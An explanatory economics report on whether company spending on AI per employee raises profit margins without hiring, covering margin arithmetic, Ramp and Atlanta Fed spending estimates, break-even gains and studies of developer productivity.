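# Does company spending on AI per worker raise profit margins without new hiring, or measured productivity?

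## What is being claimed, and how margins, headcount and productivity differ

Companies now buy artificial intelligence (AI) for their staff to use. Their spending covers subscriptions to chatbots and coding assistants, metered access to AI models, software agents that carry out multi-step tasks, and related hardware and training. AI spending per employee is the total bill for a month or a year divided by the number of employees. Many executives say this spending will bring headcount-free growth, in which revenue rises while the number of employees stays flat or falls.

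The full claim is that a firm buys AI, its employees get more done, sales rise, the firm hires nobody, and the pay it would have given new staff becomes profit. Flat headcount, a higher profit margin and higher productivity can each happen without the others, but people tend to treat evidence for one as evidence for all three.

ServiceNow, a US company that sells business software by subscription, has made a recent version of the claim. Its chief executive, Bill McDermott, said that headcount was flat in 2026 and "the revenue still grew at the same mark as last year" (Kobie, 2026, *AI let ServiceNow reduce headcount*). He said the company would normally have added 9,500 people, with 3,500 coming from two acquisitions and 6,000 from new hiring. The company hopes to save $1 billion.

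The 6,000 is McDermott's own unexplained estimate of how many people ServiceNow would otherwise have hired. Kobie points out that the company added fewer than 3,000 people between 2024 and 2025 and has never added 6,000 in one year. It had 29,187 full-time employees at the end of 2025, so 6,000 hires would have meant expanding by about a fifth. If acquisitions brought in 3,500 people and the total stayed level, roughly as many others must have left without being replaced. Acquired companies usually bring revenue too. McDermott's remark about flat headcount and steady growth also doesn't show whether ServiceNow's margin rose or whether its employees produced more per hour.

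Consultants also combine headcount and productivity. Shane Dunn, Canadian managing partner of EY-Parthenon, the strategy-consulting arm of the accounting firm EY, said in Human Resources Director's *AI will drive growth at lower headcount, CEOs believe* (2026) that when Canadian chief executives demonstrate a return on AI, their main productivity measure is "higher output without additional headcount or capital". Taken literally, this is a reasonable definition, because a firm that makes more with the same people and equipment, and without buying in extra help, has become more productive. But most firms measure output in dollars of sales, which also rise when prices do. A firm can also hold its headcount down by outsourcing work.

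### Four measures

A hypothetical firm with 1,000 employees and yearly revenue of $300 million illustrates the definitions. It pays its staff $120 million, or $120,000 each, spends $150 million on goods and services from other firms, and buys no AI. That leaves $30 million of profit.

**Revenue per employee** is revenue divided by the number of employees, here $300,000. It is popular because anyone can calculate it from an annual report. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), a paper on the large US companies in that share index, uses it as a "tractable proxy" for productivity because better measures need much richer data and stronger assumptions. The proxy is rough because it also changes with prices and outsourcing.

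**Value added** is a firm's revenue minus what it spends on purchases from other firms. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) gives the example of a kayak maker. Its gross output is its kayak sales, and its intermediate inputs, the things it uses up in production, are fibreglass, rubber, aluminium and energy. The difference is value added, which is split between its one employee's pay, taxes and profit. This report's example firm has value added of $150 million, or $150,000 per employee, of which $120,000 is pay and $30,000 is profit. AI services that a firm rents are also purchases from other firms, so their cost is subtracted from revenue when calculating value added.

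Value added also sums correctly across firms, and the total for all industries equals gross domestic product. Revenue does not sum correctly. *The OECD Productivity Manual* (Schreyer, 2001), a short account of the OECD's guide for statistical offices, gives the example of a leather factory that sells everything it makes to a shoemaker, so that adding the two firms' sales counts the leather twice.

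**Labour productivity** is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the official US figures. It counts coffee breaks and machine downtime as hours worked, but not holidays or other paid leave, according to its handbook chapter *Office of Productivity and Technology*. Statisticians usually calculate real output by dividing sales by a price index, as Schreyer explains, so that price increases don't count as extra output. If the 1,000 employees each work 10% longer and produce 10% more, revenue per employee rises but labour productivity doesn't change. Company accounts seldom give hours or the prices of what the firm sold, so outsiders use revenue per employee instead.

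Labour productivity can also rise because each worker has more equipment, which economists call capital deepening. Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. BLS splits labour productivity growth into total factor productivity, capital deepening and changes in workers' skills and experience. BLS counts software as capital, so heavy investment in AI systems could raise output per hour with little gain in total factor productivity.

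**Profit margin** is profit as a share of revenue. Operating margin is income from operations divided by net revenues, according to the *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) from the SEC, the US securities regulator. Net margin instead uses profit after interest and income tax. A tax cut therefore raises net margin even if nobody works differently, so operating margin is the better measure for judging AI. The example firm's operating margin is $30 million divided by $300 million, or 10%.

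### How flat headcount could raise the margin

Call revenue per employee r, pay per employee w and AI spending per employee s, all for the same year. Let m stand for all other operating costs as a share of revenue. Each employee then brings in r dollars, of which m × r goes on other costs, w on pay and s on AI. Profit per employee is what remains, and dividing it by r gives the operating margin:

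margin = 1 − m − (w + s)/r

An AI subscription already included in other costs must be subtracted from m before it is added to s, or it will be counted twice.

For the example firm, m is 0.5 and s is zero, so the margin is 1 − 0.5 − 120,000/300,000, or 10%. If revenue rises 10% with no hiring, revenue per employee becomes $330,000, the pay term falls from 40% of revenue to 36.4%, and the margin rises to about 13.6%. Profit rises from $30 million to $45 million.

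If the firm had instead grown by hiring 100 more people at the same pay, revenue per employee would have stayed at $300,000 and the margin at 10%, for a profit of $33 million. The $12 million difference in profit is the pay of the 100 people the firm did not hire.

Spending on AI offsets part of that gain. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) derives an average of $2,068 per worker for 2026 from US executives' plans for software, hardware, training and IT support. Setting s to that figure lowers the margin to 13.0%. The firm spends about $2.1 million on AI and avoids $12 million in pay, but the avoided pay depends entirely on the 10% rise in sales, which the example assumed. Nothing in the formula connects s to r. A firm could spend the $2,068 per worker and sell no more than before, or sell 10% more for reasons unrelated to AI.

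The calculation also holds pay and other costs constant. If employees get a 10% raise, w rises to $132,000 and the margin, before counting AI spending, falls back to 10%. Headcount is still flat and each employee still brings in more revenue, but the gain goes to employees instead of shareholders.

### How the three outcomes come apart

The same firm can produce quite different combinations of results. AI spending is zero throughout the table so that it doesn't affect the comparison.

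| What happens | Revenue per employee | Real output per hour | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $300,000 | – | 10% |
| 10% more output at the old prices, no hiring | $330,000 | up 10% | 13.6% |
| Same output at 10% higher prices | $330,000 | unchanged | 13.6% or more |
| 10% more output, prices fall with costs | $316,700 | up 10% | 10% |
| Contractors replace 100 employees at the same cost | $333,300 | unchanged, counting contractors' hours | 10% |

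In the price-rise case, the firm sells the same goods as before but charges 10% more for them. If its suppliers have also raised their prices by 10%, m stays at 0.5 and the margin is 13.6%, the same as with real growth. If suppliers have held their prices, other costs stay at $150 million and the margin rises to 18.2%. Either way, staff produce the same goods in the same hours. The chief executive could truthfully report flat headcount, record revenue per employee and a wider margin, even if AI had contributed nothing that year.

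Competition can produce the reverse, with productivity rising but not the margin. Suppose AI lets the staff make 10% more in the same hours. Materials and other purchases grow with output to $165 million, while pay stays at $120 million. The cost of each unit falls by only about 4%, because pay is under half of the firm's costs. If rivals buy the same tools and cut their prices by 4%, the firm has to follow. Its revenue is then about $316.7 million and its profit $31.7 million, so the margin is still 10%. Labour productivity is up 10%, but customers get most of the benefit, and an investor looking only at the margin would conclude that AI had failed. Deducting the $2,068 per employee spent on AI lowers the margin to 9.3%.

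Of these cases, a switch from employees to contractors is the hardest to see from outside the firm. Suppose 100 employees leave the payroll and contractors do the same work for the same $12 million. Headcount drops to 900 and revenue per employee rises 11%, but the margin does not change because the $12 million has only moved from pay to other costs. The OECD manual warns that outsourcing raises a firm's output per worker on a sales basis, and that the rise need not reflect any change in technology or efficiency. Using value added per employee instead removes most of the distortion. Value added falls by $12 million to $138 million, which is about $153,300 per remaining employee, only 2% more than before.

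The same arithmetic applies when a firm rents AI instead of hiring contractors. If it replaces 100 employees with an AI service costing $12 million a year, it will report the same 11% rise in revenue per employee and the same 10% margin, so its shareholders are no better off. A company that cites revenue per employee as proof of what AI has done therefore also needs to show how its purchases from other firms changed.

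Checking the claim starts with what a firm spends on AI per employee, over what period and on what. The next step is to work out how much extra output would cover that spending, and whether the time AI saves leads to more output at all. Comparisons between firms can then show whether heavy spenders hire fewer people and, separately, whether revenue per employee and margins rise at firms that use AI. A company's plan to grow without hiring needs checking against its later results, and executives' estimates of their AI gains against the revenue and staffing they report. National productivity statistics come last because they are the furthest from any one firm's spending. Economists still disagreed in February about whether AI was visible in those statistics, as Ma (2026) reported in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*.

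## How to measure AI spending per employee

The margin formula requires a dollar figure for s, AI spending per employee. Published estimates for 2026 range from under $200 a year to more than $120,000, partly because a few firms spend far more than the rest and partly because researchers count different costs, divide by different groups of people and report different kinds of average.

### Which costs to count

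Many companies pay for AI through subscriptions with a fixed monthly price for each user, or seat. Twenty seats at $30 each cost $600 a month whether people use them constantly or not at all. Usage-based bills rise with use and have no built-in limit. AI companies count the tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, that a model reads and writes, and charge a price per million. A programmer who sets a coding agent to work on a large program can use far more tokens than a colleague who asks a chatbot a few questions a day.

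Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described that gap in the filing for its stock-market listing. Claude Enterprise is its product for organisations, and users who did not use the coding agent Claude Code spent an average of under $75 a month, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), an article on an investor's blog. The top 5% of Claude Code adopters spent about $1,500 a month, roughly 20 times as much.

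Firms also rent computing power, buy hardware, train their staff and pay IT departments for support. Barrero and colleagues tried to capture nearly all of this spending in a March 2026 survey for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. They asked senior executives how much their firm spent in calendar 2025, and would spend in 2026, on "AI adoption and AI related technologies", including "software, subscription services, hardware, worker training, and IT staff support."

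This broad definition is suitable for measuring a firm's total AI costs, but the total needs adjusting before it goes into the margin formula. The pay of IT staff is already in w, so adding it to s would count it twice. Hardware spending also needs adjusting, because a firm that buys $1 million of servers spends the money at once but deducts the cost from its profit over several years.

Ramp, a US company that provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, uses a much narrower definition in its Ramp AI Index. According to TechInformed, Ramp counts subscriptions to language models and coding agents, tokens for a firm's own software, and rented computing. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* describes the company's list of AI vendors as "fairly narrow", essentially the main model providers, AI infrastructure companies and some specialists. It excludes training and IT salaries.

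Ramp's data also miss most of the AI that comes inside ordinary software. If the supplier of a firm's accounting package adds an AI assistant and raises the price, the whole payment is still recorded as accounting software. An executive answering the Atlanta Fed survey could include the extra cost, but would first have to estimate it. The price difference between the supplier's plans with and without the assistant is a reasonable guide, if the supplier still sells both.

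Some AI spending also has little to do with equipping employees. A firm may buy tokens to run a chatbot for its customers, or to resell inside its own product. *AI交易裂缝扩大* ("Cracks in the AI trade widen"), an article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Anysphere buys Claude tokens to run its coding tool, Cursor. Those tokens are a production cost for Anysphere, so dividing that cost by the number of staff gives a very large figure that is a poor measure of how much AI the staff use in their own work.

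Ramp has begun to separate AI spending by department. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), an update by Ramp's lead economist. Customer success and support teams accounted for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian thinks customer service chatbots may explain the increase.

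### Which employees to divide by

Suppose 200 of the example firm's 1,000 employees use AI, at $75 each a month. The firm spends $180,000 a year, which is $900 per user, or $180 per employee. The margin formula uses the $180 figure because its revenue and pay figures are also averages over the whole staff. The $900 figure is more useful to a manager deciding whether the tool is worth buying for its users.

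Spending per employee would be a less meaningful measure if AI agents did most of their work without people. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) checks for this by looking at which days of the week businesses on Ramp use tokens. Agents that worked around the clock would do about 14% of their work on Sundays. The Sunday share of token use was 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and fell to 6.3% by the third quarter of 2026, about the same as for ordinary card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. The evidence is indirect, since a chatbot that serves business customers would also be busiest on weekdays, but it gives no reason yet to stop dividing by headcount.

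The date of the headcount matters because hiring and job cuts change spending per employee even when total AI spending stays the same. If the example firm spends $2 million a year on AI, that is $2,000 for each of 1,000 employees. If it then cuts 100 jobs for unrelated reasons, spending per employee rises to $2,222. If it hires 100 people, the figure drops to $1,818. Anyone who compares current spending per employee with headcount growth will therefore tend to find that heavy spenders are shrinking, even if AI has no effect on hiring.

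Dividing AI spending by headcount from before the firm adopted AI keeps later hiring and firing from affecting the ratio. Measuring spending early, before headcount has changed much, also helps. The study of more than 21,000 US firms by Ramp and the workforce-data company Revelio Labs, announced in *Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026), ranks adopters by their early AI spending per employee.

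### Means, medians and extreme values

A few heavy spenders can raise an average far above what most firms spend. If nine firms with 100 employees each spend $200 per employee, and one firm with 1,100 employees spends $3,000 per employee, the median is $200 and the mean across the ten firms is $480. An employment-weighted mean, which weights each firm by its number of employees, is $1,740 because the heavy spender employs more than half of the workers.

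Barrero and colleagues report employment-weighted means of $1,358 per employee for 2025 and $2,068 for 2026, a rise of about half. The 2026 figure is what executives planned in March, so actual spending could differ. The researchers capped answers at the 99th percentile, counting any firm above that level as if it spent exactly that much. Without the cap, the 2026 mean is $3,108, and about a third of that comes from a handful of firms' spending above the cap.

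Most firms spend far less than either figure. More than half of the respondents expected to spend $200 or less per employee in 2026, while the top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800. Spending also varies widely by industry. Professional and business services firms expected to spend $3,470 per employee in 2026, 74% more than in 2025. Manufacturers spent $672 per employee in 2025 and expected to spend nearly $900 in 2026.

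The researchers also estimate a national total by multiplying $2,068 by the number of private-sector employees outside farming. This gives about $280 billion for 2026, which they call "eerily close" to a Stanford estimate of $285 billion. The match is weak support, because the uncapped $3,108 would give about $420 billion. Which total is more accurate depends on whether the extreme answers are mistakes or spending that firms did plan, which the cap would remove.

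### Ramp's monthly figures

Ramp uses anonymised card and bill payments instead of executives' estimates. Its data came from more than 70,000 US businesses, and from over 85,000 by its October update. Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) argues for this method on the grounds that surveys are "often unreliable" and disconnected from what businesses do. Payment records show how much a firm paid without guesswork, but they cover only Ramp's customers and only what those customers pay through Ramp.

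In its June release, Ramp put AI spending at $7,449 per employee per month among the top 1% of firms, $611 among the top 10% and $11.38 at the median firm. The July figures in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* were $7,400, $650 and $11.95.

The figures for the top groups are medians within each group, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. The top 1% figure is therefore roughly the 99.5th percentile of AI spending per employee, and the top 10% figure is roughly the 95th.

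The lowest figure, $12, is harder to interpret because Ramp attributes it to "the median firm" and TechInformed to "the median adopter". About 56% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid for AI in July. If the other 44% count as zeros, the median firm is only about a tenth of the way up the ranking of paying firms, and a typical paying firm spends much more than $12. In that case, each new adopter would also tend to raise the median, even if firms already paying for AI spent no more.

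Ramp's later updates can help check whether spending has flattened, but the figures for the top 1% change a lot after publication. In its August update, Ramp reported a 9.7% fall, from $7,976 in July to $7,205. It had already raised the July figure from $7,400 because more transactions had arrived. By the next update, July stood at $9,873, a third above the first estimate, and September at $9,568, according to SaaStr. In October, spending reached about $10,200, which Kharazian gives as a 9% rise on the month. Ramp warns that the figure is volatile because the top 1% is a small group, so a one-month fall means little.

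Growth has slowed. The top 1% figure for October is only about 3% above the revised July peak, whereas the June release showed it growing 14.1% in a single month. Growth in total spending has slowed too. 许 reports that token spending on Ramp barely grew in August and September, and according to Kharazian, AI spending rose 1.65% in October to a new peak. The top 10% were roughly flat at $801, and the median firm's spending rose by 93 cents to $16.32. The median is 43% higher than in the June release, but that is only $5 more a month.

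### The figures on a yearly basis

All figures in the table are in dollars per employee per year. Ramp's are monthly figures multiplied by 12 and rounded, so they may not match what any firm paid over a full year.

| Source and period | Median firm | Top 10% | Top 1% | Employment-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrero and colleagues, 2025 | – | – | – | $1,358 |
| Barrero and colleagues, 2026 plans | $200 or less | starts at $2,800 or more | – | $2,068 capped, $3,108 uncapped |
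| Ramp, June release | $137 | $7,300 | $89,400 | – |
| Ramp, July, first estimate | $143 | $7,800 | $88,800 | – |
| SaaStr on Ramp, September | $188 | $9,800 | $114,800 | – |
| Kharazian, October | $196 | $9,600 | $122,400 | – |

The medians from the two sources are close, at $200 or less in the Atlanta Fed survey and between $137 and $196 in Ramp's data. Some of this agreement may be luck, because Ramp leaves out hardware, training and IT staff, which lowers its figure, but its customers lean towards technology firms, which raises it.

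The $2,800 figure is the level at which the Atlanta Fed's top 10% begins, and the $7,800 figure is the middle of Ramp's top 10%, so the two don't necessarily conflict. With spending this uneven, the middle of the group should be well above its lower edge.

This unevenness is also why the median can be under $200 while the mean is above $2,000. If every firm in the top 1% of Ramp's July figures spent $88,800 per employee and every other firm spent nothing, the mean across firms would still be $888, about six times the actual median. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, and says that most of this 1% are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services.

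A median shows what an ordinary firm pays. The employment-weighted mean is right for calculating national totals and for judging whether AI spending is large enough to matter to the whole economy. Spending among the top 10% of firms suggests what a firm might pay if it used AI heavily, while the top 1% is useful mainly for predicting AI companies' revenue. Studying whether a particular firm's margin rose with its AI spending requires that firm's own bill.

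The example firm's estimated AI spending depends heavily on the choice of figure. At $200 per employee, it would spend $200,000 a year, instead of the $2.1 million calculated earlier from the Atlanta Fed's mean. At the October rate for Ramp's top 1%, it would spend $122.4 million a year, which is more than its payroll and four times its profit.

### Common errors

Monthly spending figures can be mistaken for yearly ones. The headline of PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) gives no period, but the article says the figure is for July. A reader who compared it directly with the Atlanta Fed's yearly figure of $2,068 would think that the top firms spend under four times the average. On a yearly basis, the ratio is about 43. The opposite mistake, multiplying a yearly figure by 12, would make an ordinary firm's AI spending look like a serious threat to its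 profit.

AI spending per employee in the top 1% of firms was about 620 times the median in July, so quoting it as typical is misleading. Ramp mentions prominent claims that a firm should spend as much on AI as on a software engineer's salary, but finds that even the top 1% spent less than half of that per employee at the June rate.

Ramp's data cover only what a firm pays for, but employees also use free tools and their own accounts for work, as LPL Research's *AI Adoption Rates Will Likely Rise From Here* points out. This unrecorded use could be large, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that most generative AI tools cost consumers little or nothing. It would also help explain why 78% of US firms said they used AI in the survey that Barrero and colleagues published in February, while only about 56% of Ramp's customers paid for it in July.

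Free AI use that is missing from spending data weakens comparisons between firms, though it doesn't affect the calculation of a firm's margin because the firm doesn't pay for it. If employees at a firm with no AI budget use free chatbots every day, the firm is counted as a non-user even though it belongs partly in the group that uses AI. Any benefit its employees get raises the non-users' results and makes paid AI look less effective than it is.

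Ramp's customers lean towards startups and technology firms, as SaaStr notes, so they don't represent the whole economy. 许 reports Ramp data showing that startups with venture capital spend $76 per employee a month on AI, more than ten times as much as firms owned by private equity. Ramp's data on individual models come from a separate product for managing token spending, whose users lean slightly further towards technology.

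The Atlanta Fed's industry figures illustrate how much this can distort an average. Suppose professional and business services firms employ 80% of the workers in a sample and manufacturers employ the other 20%. Their planned spending for 2026 would average about $2,960 per employee. With the proportions reversed, it would average about $1,410. The first average is about twice the second, even though planned spending per employee within each industry is the same. A company that wants a benchmark should therefore compare itself with firms in its own industry.

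### Why bills can rise while token prices fall

A usage-based bill is the number of tokens multiplied by the price per token, so it can rise even when the price falls, if use grows enough. According to Ramp, the average price that businesses on its platform paid for a million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 by the August update. At those prices, a firm that used 69% more tokens would have paid the same as before.

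In October, the average price of tokens fell 21%, but businesses spent 2.1% more on tokens from OpenAI and 0.5% more on tokens from Anthropic, Kharazian reports. If the price drop applied equally to both companies, their business customers must have used 27% to 29% more tokens. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, describes the same pattern of falling prices and rising spending over a longer period. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen faster than for any earlier transformative technology, yet OpenAI's own spending on AI for coding has soared.

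The average price per token can fall even when no AI company cuts its prices, because customers switch to cheaper models. Anthropic's Fable 5 cost roughly $10 per million tokens in July, twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ramp found that Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic but 11.4% of the money they spent on them. Some businesses have since made a cheaper model the default for all staff, according to Ramp. This can lower a firm's bill even if its employees use AI as much as before.

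Newer models may also need fewer or cheaper tokens to finish a job. SaaStr reports that Anthropic says in its filing that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Claude Opus 5. A firm that is billed by usage and runs the same tasks as before adds the saving to its profit. A firm that pays a fixed price per seat saves nothing until its supplier lowers that price.

How much further bills will rise depends on how many more uses firms find as AI gets cheaper. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, suspects that demand for computing may be unlimited only when computing is almost free. The article that quotes him also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that total token use grew about 18-fold between December 2025 and late September. Both can be right, since an 18-fold rise in use would leave total spending unchanged if the price per token fell by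 about 94%.

Dollars per employee are therefore the right measure of a firm's AI costs, but a poor measure of how its use of AI changes over time. If a firm's AI bill falls from $2,000 to $1,800 per employee while the price of tokens falls by a quarter, the firm is using 20% more tokens per employee.

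## How much extra output the spending must produce, and where saved time goes

AI costs the example firm $2,068 per employee, less than 2% of what it pays its staff, so a small gain would cover the cost. The break-even gain is the smallest rise in revenue per employee that keeps the firm's profit margin, or its profit in dollars, at least as high as before it bought AI. Whether a firm reaches it depends on what happens to the time AI saves, and much of that time produces nothing the firm can sell.

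### The break-even gain

In the margin formula, r is revenue per employee, w is pay, s is AI spending and m is the share of revenue that goes on other costs. Before the firm buys AI, pay takes w/r of its revenue. Afterwards, pay and AI together take (w + s)/r. The margin holds only if revenue per employee grows by the same percentage as the cost of an employee, which has gone from w to w + s:

rise that keeps the margin = s/w

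For the example firm this is 2,068/120,000, or 1.7%. Revenue per employee has to go from $300,000 to about $305,200.

Keeping profit in dollars takes less. The firm keeps 1 − m of each extra dollar of revenue after other costs, and for each employee those amounts have to add up to s:

rise that keeps profit in dollars = s/(r(1 − m))

That is 2,068/150,000, or 1.4%. The firm then earns the same $30 million on slightly higher revenue, so its margin falls from 10% to 9.9%.

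A firm whose sales don't grow at all can still pay for AI by employing fewer people. Each remaining employee costs w + s instead of w, so the old pay budget covers only w/(w + s) of the old staff:

staff cut that pays for the AI = s/(w + s)

The table applies all three formulas to the example firm. The lowest spending level is Ramp's July figure for the median firm, the middle one is the Atlanta Fed survey's mean for 2026, and the highest is Ramp's July figure for the top 1%.

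| AI spending per employee per year | Rise in revenue per employee that keeps the margin | Rise that keeps profit in dollars | Staff cut that pays for the AI, with revenue fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $143 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $2,068 | 1.7% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| $88,800 | 74% | 59% | 43% |

If revenue rose in line with working time, a firm with median AI spending would need about three extra minutes of work per employee in a 40-hour week to keep its margin. A firm spending $2,068 per employee would need 41 minutes. At $88,800 per employee, a firm with 1,000 employees would need almost 30 extra hours a week from each of them, or would have to cut 425 jobs. These figures assume pay of $120,000, but the mostly venture-backed firms that spend $88,800 probably pay more. With pay of $250,000, they would need 36% more working time or a 26% staff cut.

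These results assume that prices and pay stay the same and that other costs rise in line with revenue. That last assumption suits a manufacturer better than a software company, which can serve another customer at little extra cost. If other costs stayed at $150,000 per employee, a firm spending $2,068 per employee on AI would need only 0.8% more revenue to maintain its margin and 0.7% more to maintain its profit. If other costs did rise with revenue, giving everyone a 1% raise would increase the extra revenue needed to maintain the margin from 1.7% to 2.7%.

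The staff-cut formula also assumes that the AI bill shrinks with the staff. That is reasonable for subscriptions, but less so for agents that take over the work of the people who left. If the total bill stayed at $88.8 million, the firm would have to cut 74% of its jobs rather than 43%. Severance pay would add to the cost in the first year.

Any gain from AI must come on top of the growth that would have happened without it. If revenue per employee was going to rise 5% anyway, a firm spending $2,068 per employee on AI needs a rise of 6.8% to keep the spending from lowering its margin, and a larger rise to gain anything from the purchase.

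In the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work*, users of generative AI reported saving 5.4% of their work hours, or about 2.2 hours a week. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used it for work in the past week, according to the bank's FRED Blog. If the example firm matched both figures, its staff would save an average of 2.1% of their working time. The firm would have to turn about four-fifths of that time into revenue to maintain its profit margin while spending $2,068 per employee on AI, or about two-thirds to maintain its profit in dollars.

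### Whether tasks get faster

Suppose AI saves an employee an hour on a report. The firm gains only if it pays for fewer hours, or if the employee spends the hour on other useful work that colleagues check and finish and a customer pays for. Sometimes AI doesn't save the hour, and even when it does, review queues, corrections, tasks that AI doesn't help with, weak demand and falling prices can all keep it from raising profit.

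The early experiments mostly gave people one well-defined task. In the best known, developers built a small web server 55.8% faster with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type (Imas, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*). The experiment involved 95 developers, and *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, found its result repeated more often than any other productivity number. Customer-support agents resolved 14% to 15% more issues per hour with an AI assistant. Consultants using AI worked 25% faster on tasks that suited it but did 19 percentage points worse on one that didn't. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three company trials with 4,867 developers and found that those with AI completed 26% more tasks. Economist Anders Humlum told Fortune (2025) that most of this earlier research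 covered the occupations "where the time savings are largest."

Copilot at first only completed lines of code, but coding agents now write and test whole changes, some of them without a developer watching. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimate that autocomplete raised developers' coding activity by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total rise to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

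In an earlier trial by the research organisation METR, by contrast, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI, according to Imas, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The 16 developers did 246 tasks in early 2025 on open-source software they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial were 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits were 4% faster (METR, 2026). Both confidence intervals include zero, so the data don't rule out a small slowdown. But these estimates are probably too low, because some developers refused to join rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI.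 METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

In a progress report the same month, METR (2026) concluded that newer models do cause "material acceleration". That seems right for developers, though we can't tell from the trial by how much. The early slowdown is a poor guide to current tools, but still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of the time they save.

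### What people do with the freed time

Employees who finish early because of AI may not tell anyone. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a study of Korean workers, found that AI cut the time they needed for their work by 3.8%, but that those who saved more time produced hardly any more than those who saved less. Workers took most of the saved time as leisure during working hours. The firm then pays for the same hours and gets about the same output, while also paying for AI.

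*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 7,137 office workers at 66 firms. Some got an AI tool inside the email, meeting and writing software they already used. In the second half of the six-month trial, those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside regular hours. The researchers detected no change in the number or mix of workers' tasks.

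Employees benefit from working shorter evenings, and output per hour rises if they do the same work in less time. But the firm's revenue and salary bill stay the same, so AI can raise labour productivity, correctly measured, while its cost lowers the profit margin.

Employees may also fill the time with work that matters less. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, with separate questions about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data dashboard. If this takes one hour instead of ten by hand, the researcher can report saving nine hours. But the researcher might never have built the dashboard without AI, and the project may not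 need it.

The survey isn't good evidence for the size of either gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold rise in value. It could see public results for two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The gap between the two answers is more informative, because the same people gave both. A firm that multiplies hours saved by hourly pay is using the larger number, so it will tend to overstate its return.

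At some software firms, engineers use the time AI frees up to do more work, mostly of the same kind. Chen and Stratton, in *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, classified about 17 million entries from the task-tracking software of 500 companies. Before AI, 54% of an engineer's monthly tasks were coding tasks that AI could readily help with. Adoption raised that share by one percentage point. Engineers weren't moving into planning or design, as many people had predicted they would. The study covers Copilot and the code editor Cursor, not agents that work alone, so the pattern may have changed since.

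### From more code to finished software

Software is the best place to follow extra work towards a finished product, because programmers' systems record each stage. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it goes in. The company put no limit on AI use.

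The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, or proposed code changes. The monthly average per developer roughly doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate AI's effect, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is a rise of about 46%. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026. Better models or automated review could explain some of it, but the data aren't enough to determine how much.

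Even the 46% is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but productive people may simply use more AI. The gain was much larger in newer code than in code from before 2022, where it was too small to distinguish from zero.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain, though they may matter more elsewhere. A report by the software-analytics company Multitudes, described in Scientific American, found 27.2% more completed pull requests alongside 19.6% more code submitted outside working hours.

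Review was the bottleneck, as the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The company coped by handing much of the checking to AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68% and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

Quality did not visibly suffer, as the share of changes that reversed earlier ones stayed flat. But reversals are a crude measure that misses many defects, and pull requests that fixed bugs rose faster than those that added features. It is unclear whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or with new ones in AI-written code. If many of the bugs were new, part of the apparent gain in output is rework.

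The company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The later figure is about $19 for each pull request, more than ten times as much as before. If the example firm spent $856 a month, or $10,272 a year, on every employee, it would need 8.6% more revenue per employee to keep its margin. A 46% gain would easily exceed that if revenue rose as fast as pull requests.

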